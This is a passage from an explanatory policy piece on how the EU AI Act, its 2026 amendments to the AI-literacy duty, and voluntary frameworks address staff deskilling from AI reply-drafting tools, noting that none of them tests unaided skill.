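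Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives their start dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Whether the rules will cover a reply tool depends on its provider's intended use, and a tool that only drafts ordinary customer-service messages may well fall outside them.

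A broader duty already applies to organisations that provide AI systems or use them professionally, but lawmakers weakened it in July 2026. The AI Act originally required them to do their best to ensure that staff had enough "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly and understand its risks. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that organisations now have to support the development of AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Knowing how a drafting tool can fail is useful, but it is a different skill from answering a distressed client.

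Voluntary guidance goes further on deskilling but doesn't include a test of unaided skill either. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) lists measures for researchers, engineers and ethics reviewers, including eight under the heading "Limit Over-reliance and Deskilling". Among the eight are telling staff when to question the AI, designing screens that discourage hasty approval, training users in the system's limits, and periodically reviewing patterns of reliance. None of them tests unaided skill, so a service could adopt all eight and still miss a decline in its counsellors' skill. Prégent and Grinbaum say the list is incomplete and invite readers to add to it, so an organisation could add an unaided test.

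Under another of their measures, the system shouldn't penalise users for rejecting its suggestions. A service can still penalise them through its pay scheme. If it pays a bonus for handling more chats per hour, as the American software company did, an agent who stops to rewrite a poor draft may lose money.

The nearest thing to a skills test is in Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy proposal with no legal force. It recommends a documented assessment, at least once a year, for people who operate or oversee high-risk systems. For staff who regularly use an ordinary chatbot or text generator, it recommends only training records and a written explanation of why the training suits the job. Interface notes that such records show only that the training took place, and it wants validated tests before anyone issues certificates. But the annual assessment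 covers skills such as recognising a malfunction and knowing when to override the system, so a counsellor could pass it without knowing what to write when the system is down.
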